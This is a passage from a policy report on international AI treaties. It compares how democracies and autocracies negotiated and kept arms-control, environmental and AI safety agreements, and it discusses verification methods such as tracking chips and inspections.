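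The Americans largely won, though the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with private companies. The National Law Review points out that a state can change its declaration at any time. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called the arrangement "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the whole convention to companies.

The concession may have achieved very little. All five countries signed, but by late 2026 none had ratified, and Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will do so under Donald Trump. Negotiators can weaken a treaty to win a government's support and then lose that support after an election, leaving the weaker text in place. An autocracy's support does not depend on elections, although its rulers can also change their minds.

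The EU and the United States reversed positions on national security. EU governments insisted on keeping their security services outside the EU's AI Act, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, so that a government with no respect for human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The Americans eventually gave way.

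The American argument is that a demanding treaty will keep out autocracies that dislike its duties, so nobody has to decide which countries count as democracies. The exemption removes most of that effect, because China could accept limits on welfare algorithms far more easily than limits on its police and intelligence agencies. The EU obtained this concession, which would make it easier for China to join, without China taking part in the negotiations.

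Civil society groups won some provisions, including a duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and a requirement that exempt security activities respect international law. But governments excluded these groups from the drafting sessions, and the drafts were confidential.

GPPi (2026), the research institute where Hoxtell works, describes both compromises as politically necessary to secure broad participation. That is convincing for the compromise on private companies, but less so for the one on national security, because the most important country outside Europe wanted the opposite. A treaty among the EU's members alone would probably have had the same exemption, so the exemption reflects what the core members wanted rather than a concession to add others.

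Hungary, an electoral autocracy, was among the EU states that preferred a widely accepted text to an ambitious one, but so were Germany, France, Spain, Ireland and Estonia. They gave up little because the AI Act already bound them to stricter rules, and EU officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the convention has little depth for EU states, whoever else joins.

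Hoxtell relied partly on interviews with seven unnamed people, including a Commission official, a campaigner and a company representative. He describes no role for Türkiye or Azerbaijan, which had votes as members of the Council. They may have lobbied quietly, or they may have had no need to, since the EU was already arguing for the exemption that would help them most. The drafting therefore shows that democracies can weaken a treaty on their own, but not that autocracies would have accepted a stronger one.

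### Weak wording and weak enforcement

A text can be weak because it requires so little that a government could comply without changing anything, or because it demands a lot but nothing happens to a government that ignores it. The table compares the main texts on both of these weaknesses, which are easy to confuse.

| Text | Autocracies involved | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | A few, none of them a leading AI power | Firm for public bodies, flexible for companies, exempts national security | Binding once in force, with review by other members |
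| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Nearly all | Strong on surveillance and social scoring | Voluntary |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Nearly all; Russia proposed it | Strong on police cooperation, with safeguards that depend heavily on national law | Binding after 40 ratifications |
| Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations, 2023 to 2025 | Several, including China at Bletchley and Paris | Mostly general | Voluntary |
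| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Many, including Russia and China | No rules yet | Undecided |

The UNESCO text is the clearest case of strong wording without legal force. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", with no exception for national security. China accepted the text, although following it would mean dismantling much of its surveillance system. The Council of Europe's convention, which democracies did most to shape, contains no such ban and does not cover national security.

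So wide membership does not always weaken an agreement's wording. Negotiators also did not drop a binding version to win over China or Russia, because UNESCO's members had decided in 2019, before drafting began, that the text would be a recommendation, which governments apply voluntarily.

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and was still outside it in 2021, so the leading AI power did not help write the strongest text on surveillance, although almost every autocracy did. An American delegation might have strengthened the section on surveillance, as it tried to do with the Council of Europe's security exemption, and weakened the sections on companies.

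### Two treaties on cybercrime

Governments have written two treaties on cybercrime, one led by democracies and one open to everyone from the start. The Council of Europe adopted the first, the Budapest Convention, in 2001, and countries on several continents have joined it. Russia never joined, and it objected especially to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking the second country's government, if someone with the right to disclose the data agrees.

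Russia proposed a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin negotiations, and most democracies opposed the idea. Russia's 2021 draft would have criminalised online "extremism" and calls for subversive activity, charges that are easy to use against critics. The other negotiators rejected these offences. The treaty that the Assembly adopted by consensus in December 2024 has a list of offences fairly close to the Budapest Convention's, covering hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse material.

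Autocracies also failed to remove an important safeguard, a clause saying that nobody may interpret the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. In August 2024 Iran asked for a vote to delete it and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus. If every decision had required consensus, Iran alone could have blocked the clause.

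Hoxtell reports the view of a civil society interviewee that strong regional treaties lead to weaker copies at the UN, because states that dislike the original try to dilute it. The cybercrime treaties fit this pattern only partly. Russia wanted an alternative to the Budapest Convention, but the UN treaty is strong in some respects. It obliges members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, which it defines as one carrying a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

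Wide membership matters most for that duty. Suppose a government punishes insults to its president with five years in prison. Such an insult counts as a serious crime, so that government could ask another member for a critic's messages. The other member may refuse if it has good reason to think the government wants to punish someone for political opinions. A careful democracy would probably refuse, but a friendly autocracy might hand the messages over.

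Human rights groups and large technology companies opposed the treaty partly for this reason. They feared harm from governments complying with the treaty, which is a different problem from the shallow promises that Downs and colleagues described. An AI agreement could have a similar fault if it required members to share tools for detecting "harmful" content or to help trace the people who produced it. Because the Budapest Convention remains open, democracies could stay out of the UN treaty and still cooperate with one another. The EU and the United Kingdom nevertheless signed the UN treaty in Hanoi in October 2025, alongside Russia and China, while the United States did not.

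### Summits and autonomous weapons

The summit declarations allow a rough comparison between texts with and without China. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised severe risks from the most capable models in general terms. Six months later, it did not endorse the more specific Seoul ministerial statement. The Seoul signatories named dangers such as models that help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons, and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

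Removing a reluctant autocracy may not explain that, because ten other autocracies signed in Seoul, and the negotiators there could build on Bletchley and on six months of further work. A second text is often more detailed than a first, even if the same governments write both.

China returned to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which did not include the thresholds. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) described a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that called for wider access to the technology, warned against concentrated markets and set up an observatory for AI's energy use. The British government declined to sign because the text lacked practical clarity, according to Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact*. France and India, the summit's co-hosts, had chosen an agenda much broader than safety. Blaming China for the missing thresholds would require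 evidence that it asked for their removal or that the hosts left them out to please it.

Governments have been negotiating for 13 years, under a UN treaty on conventional arms, over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, but that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. A powerful democracy and a powerful autocracy both preferred a weak outcome, probably because each expects to use such weapons.

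The Geneva talks proceed by consensus, so either country could have stopped them. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to continue work on the subject, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 states abstaining. So few states withheld support that most of the world's autocracies must have voted in favour. Backing more talks commits a government to very little, but most of those autocracies have no advanced weapons programme to protect and some reason to fear other countries' programmes. Their interests on this subject are closer to those of Austria or Mexico, which have campaigned for binding rules, than to Russia's.

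## How autocracies have kept arms control and safety agreements

Autocracies ought to be most likely to keep agreements on weapons and pollution. A ruler may gain from torturing opponents, but a smallpox epidemic or a thinner ozone layer would harm the ruler's own country too. Most autocracies seem to have kept these agreements, but a few have broken them on an enormous scale.

### Does the type of government matter?

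Outside human rights, researchers disagree about whether autocracies break more promises than democracies. In a 2003 study of wartime alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely to abandon their allies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued the next year that democracies may be the less reliable allies, partly because their governments change so often. In Simmons's 2000 study of the International Monetary Fund's currency rules, the rule of law predicted compliance better than democracy did.

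Foreign investors also bring few claims against autocracies under investment treaties. By about 2013, they had brought 19 against Mexico, 15 against Canada and none against Qatar or Belarus. Autocrats may treat investors well, or investors there may prefer to settle quietly.

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued in 2014 that one-party states cooperate more readily than personalist dictatorships, where one leader dominates the institutions. They said this is because a party can remove its leader, its policies change more slowly, and outsiders can see more of how it makes decisions. They tested this with a database of dealings between governments from 1990 to 2004, which software had extracted from news reports, and one-party states did cooperate more. But they counted cooperative acts, so the result doesn't show whether one-party states are better at keeping agreements. China is a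 one-party state, but Xi Jinping has concentrated much more power in himself since those years, so the finding is less reassuring about China now than it would have been in 2004.

Trade ties may also matter. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, found that autocracies became less likely to start military disputes as they became more central in the network of trade agreements.

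Researchers have studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty most closely. Its members without nuclear weapons promise never to seek them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, six of those studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant effect.

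Fuhrmann and Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than non-members that seemed about equally willing to accept such commitments. They estimated that willingness from each government's record of joining other treaties, to try to address sceptics' objection that the treaty attracts countries that never wanted a bomb. The comparison is fragile because so few countries stayed out. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and the first three have nuclear weapons.

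No country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, and only North Korea has withdrawn. Several members have tried, though. Since 1991 the IAEA's governing board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of their inspection agreements, and all six were autocracies at the time of the breach. The board may have been gentler with friendlier governments, since it made no such finding against South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Still, these six are a small share of the dozens of autocracies that have belonged to the treaty.

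Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that personalist dictators are especially drawn to nuclear weapons, because they see the weapons as protection for their rule and face fewer constraints at home. Earlier studies missed this because they compared autocracies as a single group with democracies.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

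The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the weapons programme it had promised to end. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, whose agents included plague, anthrax and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described what he had worked on. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme existed and ordered it to stop. The Harvard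 biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits ended within a few years. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and nobody punished it for keeping them closed.

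The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against the idea that autocracies keep agreements that protect them too, since smallpox would have killed Russians as easily as Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled his superiors telling him that the Americans were cheating as well, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Because the United States had stopped before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, its compliance probably owed little to the treaty.

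### Iraq and the inspections that missed its programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein secretly enlarged a programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material and buildings Iraq had declared, and scientists on the secret programme used other buildings on the same site. One of their methods was an electromagnetic technique from the 1940s that few people were looking for because most foreign experts considered it obsolete.

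Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. In June of that year they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. More documents emerged after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995.

The inspectors dismantled the programme, and the IAEA strengthened its rules. Its Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states to make much fuller declarations and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples there. The protocol is voluntary, but it is now in force in about 140 states.

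Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) draws on Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraq and Libya. Personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them, because personal rule weakens the state institutions that a large technical project needs. They are also more dangerous if they succeed. The weakness of their institutions is less reassuring for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a private company can supply the expertise that a ministry lacks.

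Iraq also shows that good inspections do not help if other governments ignore the findings. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and an American search team later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

### Syria and chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. In August 2013, its forces had killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to declare and give up its whole stockpile under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

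By June 2014, Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. That was a real change in conduct, and it kept the chemicals away from Islamic State, which was then seizing large parts of the country. But Assad kept some of his weapons. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later killed 43.

Hospitals, survivors, journalists and laboratory samples exposed the breach. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government for Khan Shaykhun in October 2017, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. The OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not protect Assad there. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. The United States also launched air strikes after each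 attack. Assad never gave a full account of his weapons. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that it needed to inspect more than 100 sites, about four times as many as Syria had declared.

The ban on chemical weapons looks like a safety duty, since any country might suffer a chemical attack, but it also limited how Assad could fight an uprising against his rule. That may be why he broke it even though he knew inspectors were watching. An autocrat with no rebels to fight would have lost much less by keeping the same promise, and most such autocrats have kept it.

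### CFC-11 and the foam factories of eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China announced that it had stopped in 2007, after receiving about $150 million from the treaty's fund to close its factories.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US government's atmospheric research agency, and his colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although almost nobody was supposed to be making it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using it to make foam.

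In 2019, Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes of the gas when the wind blew from there, and the researchers used computer models to trace the air back to its origin. Emissions in eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. That rise accounted for 40 to 60% of the worldwide increase. The source of the rest is unknown, partly because few stations monitor the air from other industrial regions.

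Chinese officials disputed the scale of the problem, but they inspected thousands of companies and closed illegal plants. By 2019 worldwide emissions were back near their level before the rise. The treaty's members never penalised China.

There is no evidence that Beijing ordered or wanted the cheating. Companies did it because CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes, and local officials failed to stop them. Companies in democracies also cheat to save money. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that hid their pollution during official tests, and was caught after American researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

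### How long cheating lasted

All four governments were autocracies. Because every case is a breach that somebody eventually proved, the cases can show how cheating comes to light but not how often autocracies cheat.

| Case | Inspection rights at the time | Decisive evidence | Approximate years from breach to proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | None | Defectors, then an admission | 17 |
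| Iraq's nuclear programme | Declared sites only | Defeat in war, then inspections | 9 |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Declared sites, and others on a member's request | Victims and samples | 4 |
| CFC-11 in China | None, but anyone could measure the air | Monitoring stations abroad | 6 |

Routine inspections of declared sites did not expose any of these breaches on their own. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has. The breach that took longest to discover was the one where outsiders had neither inspectors nor an independent way of measuring.

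Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while each side's inspectors watched the other. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Russia may have cheated because the inspections had stopped, or because Vladimir Putin's government wanted the missile more than Mikhail Gorbachev's had.

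Some arms agreements also end without anyone breaking them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined, according to *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* by the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours arms control. American officials have accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denies. The treaty banning such tests is not in force, and both countries have signed but not ratified it.

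Governments may also resent an agreement that treats them unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for now while the others give up the right to have any. Argentine officials called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. China's government might see similar inequality in a limit on AI models that left American companies permanently ahead.

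### American and Chinese promises on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no commitments. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the talks as a way to manage AI's risks. China seemed to see them more as part of steadying its overall relationship with the United States.

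On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that the military use of AI calls for caution. Neither accepted any checks on compliance. The nuclear promise was easy to make, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and letting a computer decide would also mean giving up power. Both sides have probably kept the promise, but nobody outside the two governments can confirm it.

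No official AI dialogue between the US and China followed in 2025. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold AI talks, which were planned for September and would be the first under Trump. Officials held the talks that month as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

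Days later, Trump and Xi agreed on the AI safety channel and regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where Beijing writes "AI". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found a larger difference in the agenda. Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release testing and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date for the round due that month or who would staff the channel.

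The Soviet Union's response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident is a reason for caution about such channels. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials said nothing to other countries until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within months governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union joined. Radiation crosses borders and sets off alarms, so governments cannot hide a nuclear accident for long. A government could hide an AI incident inside a company's network much more easily, and democracies might be tempted to do so too.

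Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up. But talks can be useful before they produce any rules. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, and China presumably expects to learn something as well.

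### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Companies have made more specific promises than governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define in it the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

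METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks by late 2025.

| Home of the company | Signed | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada, France and South Korea | 4 | 2 | Mistral, Samsung |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |

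Eleven of the 15 companies based in democracies had published a framework, compared with one of the five based in autocracies. If where a company is based had no effect on whether it published, a gap at least this large in the democracies' favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap is suggestive, but one or two more frameworks from companies in autocracies would shrink it considerably.

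The exception is G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the ruling family. It depends on American chips, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 under a deal that included security assurances to the American government, so it had more reason than Zhipu to reassure Washington. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, has the same rulers and published nothing, so autocratic government alone does not explain the difference.

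In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed commitments on testing and security drawn up by a Chinese industry association. Chinese law already requires companies to test public chatbots and register them with the authorities, though the tests deal largely with banned content. A company that reports privately to a regulator may see little reason to publish a framework for foreigners. But Zhipu did promise to publish one, and its GLM models are now among the strongest that anyone can download.

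Publishing a safety policy is also the easiest part of the promise, and Western companies have been less careful about the rest. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft policy, which applied to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, and 60 British members of parliament later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Western companies' advantage is therefore mostly in having published policies, though these let critics quote a company's own rules when it breaks them.

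### Why cheating on AI may be easier and more profitable

Banned weapons and gases tend to leave physical traces. An enrichment plant sheds particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, anthrax kills people downwind, and CFC-11 drifts to a monitoring station in another country. Skipping a safety test leaves no such trace. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what a company is training there or whether anyone checked the result. There are no inspections under any AI agreement so far, so governments are in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union's critics after the 1979 anthrax leak, who suspected a violation but could not inspect the site.

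The commercial gain from cheating is probably larger too. A company has an incentive to cheat when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a foam maker would save $1 million by using CFC-11 and face a $5 million fine, cheating pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If an AI company would earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model three months early without the required tests, and face a $5 billion fine, cheating pays at any chance below 60%. To deter the AI company, governments would have to be three times as likely to catch it as the foam maker, or equally likely to catch it and triple its fine.

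The Chinese government would also have more to lose from enforcing an AI agreement. It lost little by closing the country's illegal foam plants, but if Moonshot or DeepSeek broke a safety rule, enforcing the rule would hold back one of China's most valuable companies in a race with the United States. The US government would face the same problem with OpenAI, though American courts, journalists and employees could make it harder to ignore a violation.

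Open-weight models are the closest thing AI has to a monitoring station, because anyone can test them without permission, as the British and American institutes did with Chinese ones. Outsiders can therefore check some things about Zhipu's models that they cannot check about a model OpenAI keeps on its own servers. But they can do so only after release, and tests of a finished model cannot show which precautions its developers took.

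## Treaty designs that bind reluctant members

Breaking an AI agreement would probably be easier to hide and more profitable than making a banned gas, so an AI treaty needs stronger safeguards than most treaties have. The broadest evidence about which safeguards work comes from a 2022 review by the lawyer Steven Hoffman and his colleagues. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, and pooled the 82 that gave enough detail. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims.

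Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve them, while clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier defines enforcement in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

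Reciprocity may explain why trade treaties differ from human rights treaties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, a paper about drug-resistant infections, points out that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions, so each has a reason to bring a case when another breaks its commitments. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. Disarmament treaties, the closest match for AI safety duties, rely on independent inspectors instead.

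Hoffman's review cannot show how large any treaty's effect was. To combine studies of very different subjects, his team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with an uncertainty of half a percentage point, would score 4. A treaty that cut pollution by 20%, with an uncertainty of ten points, would score only 2. A high score means researchers can be confident there was some effect.

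The result on enforcement is also less secure than the result on trade. Governments may agree to penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which could explain the result. The pooled studies cover 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and an average can hide successes. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* calls the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty banning landmines "extremely effective". Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared, although Syria did not declare everything it had.

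Smaller negotiating groups produced larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. According to their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the reviewers planned before seeing the results to compare treaties by enforcement and number of members, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance pattern.

Studies that looked for treaty effects at signing found the largest ones. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when treaties entered into force. His team thinks the negotiations themselves influence governments. Another possible explanation is that governments reform in order to join, as Japan did with its equal employment law. Either way, the best time to demand something of a reluctant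 state may be before it becomes a member.

### The terms of joining

Existing members can set entry conditions without the applicant's consent, and the applicant must then change its law or practice or stay out. The political scientist Judith Kelley studied European pressure over the treatment of ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania, and found that persuasion alone rarely changed policy, but conditions attached to membership often did. Todd Allee and Jamie Scalera found that countries that went through demanding negotiations to join the world trade system saw large gains in trade afterwards, while those that joined almost automatically, many of them former colonies, did not.

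Entry conditions lose most of their force once a state has joined. Hungary met the EU's conditions and joined in 2004, but V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy. Strict conditions can also take a long time to meet. China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the WTO in 2001, and an AI treaty could not wait that long for a country whose developers are only months behind the leaders. A short list of conditions would suit an AI treaty better. For example, the treaty could require a state to register its large data centres and admit a first team of inspectors before it receives any benefits of membership.

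Treaties can attract reluctant states by giving them lighter duties or later deadlines than other members. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries go on making the main ozone-destroying gases until 2010, 14 years longer than rich countries. Even so, China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually followed. But the later deadline created a loophole that smugglers used during the 1990s to bring gases from countries that could still make them into countries that could not.

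All the members have to agree to a later deadline for some countries. In an AI treaty, they could safely give a country with no advanced developers a few extra years to set up a testing institute. Giving China extra time would defeat the treaty's purpose, because China has advanced developers.

Limits on reservations stop a state from joining a treaty while exempting itself from the difficult parts. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 with a reservation that it need not observe any term that conflicts with Islamic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main articles. A state that joins can escape that limit only by leaving.

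Binding terms may deter mainly democracies from joining. The political scientist Eric Neumayer found in 2007 that liberal democracies attached more reservations to human rights treaties than other states did. A government that expects its courts to apply a treaty has more reason to read it carefully.

Even if a treaty bans reservations, a parliament can still pass a law that has the same effect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of MIRI's proposed agreement to halt work on superintelligence. They cite the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for making companies obey a treaty. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

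### Checking compliance through chips

Most AI treaty proposals would regulate models according to the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and large amounts of computation require specialised chips that inspectors can count. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would begin between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

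The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used about three times that much for its V3 model in 2024, so the ban would stop work that many companies already do. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Under the draft, members would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move them into declared sites. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

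The 16-chip limit is based on computing time. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table extends the calculation to larger hidden groups of chips. The last column uses 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report their training.

| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Chance of discovery, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
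|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very high | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips could break the draft's main limit in under two weeks, and Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone would find the chips. Training one of the largest models would take many more chips and be much harder to hide.

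However, better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing work needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would be one eighty-first of the original amount, so the 1,000 hidden chips could reach in two weeks a level of ability that would have taken them three years at the start.

For this reason the draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, though that ban is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside former AI companies, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Tracking that many people looks feasible, but interviews become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. They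 acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track researchers.

Chips that could report their own use would reduce the need for inspectors on site. A 2024 estimate was that chips able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and later work citing it reported no known significant progress. Until such chips exist, inspectors need regular physical access to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think the layers could eventually work together, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

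Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible verification method, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally checks built into the hardware. The first two need little or no cooperation from the state under suspicion. Customs officers in other countries can count the advanced chips it buys, and satellites can measure the heat from its data centres, but neither method can replace on-site inspectors.

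A treaty that allowed dangerous models under certain conditions would need checks on the models as well as the chips. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI Security Institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so an inspector could confirm that a company had run every required test and still not know whether its model was dangerous.

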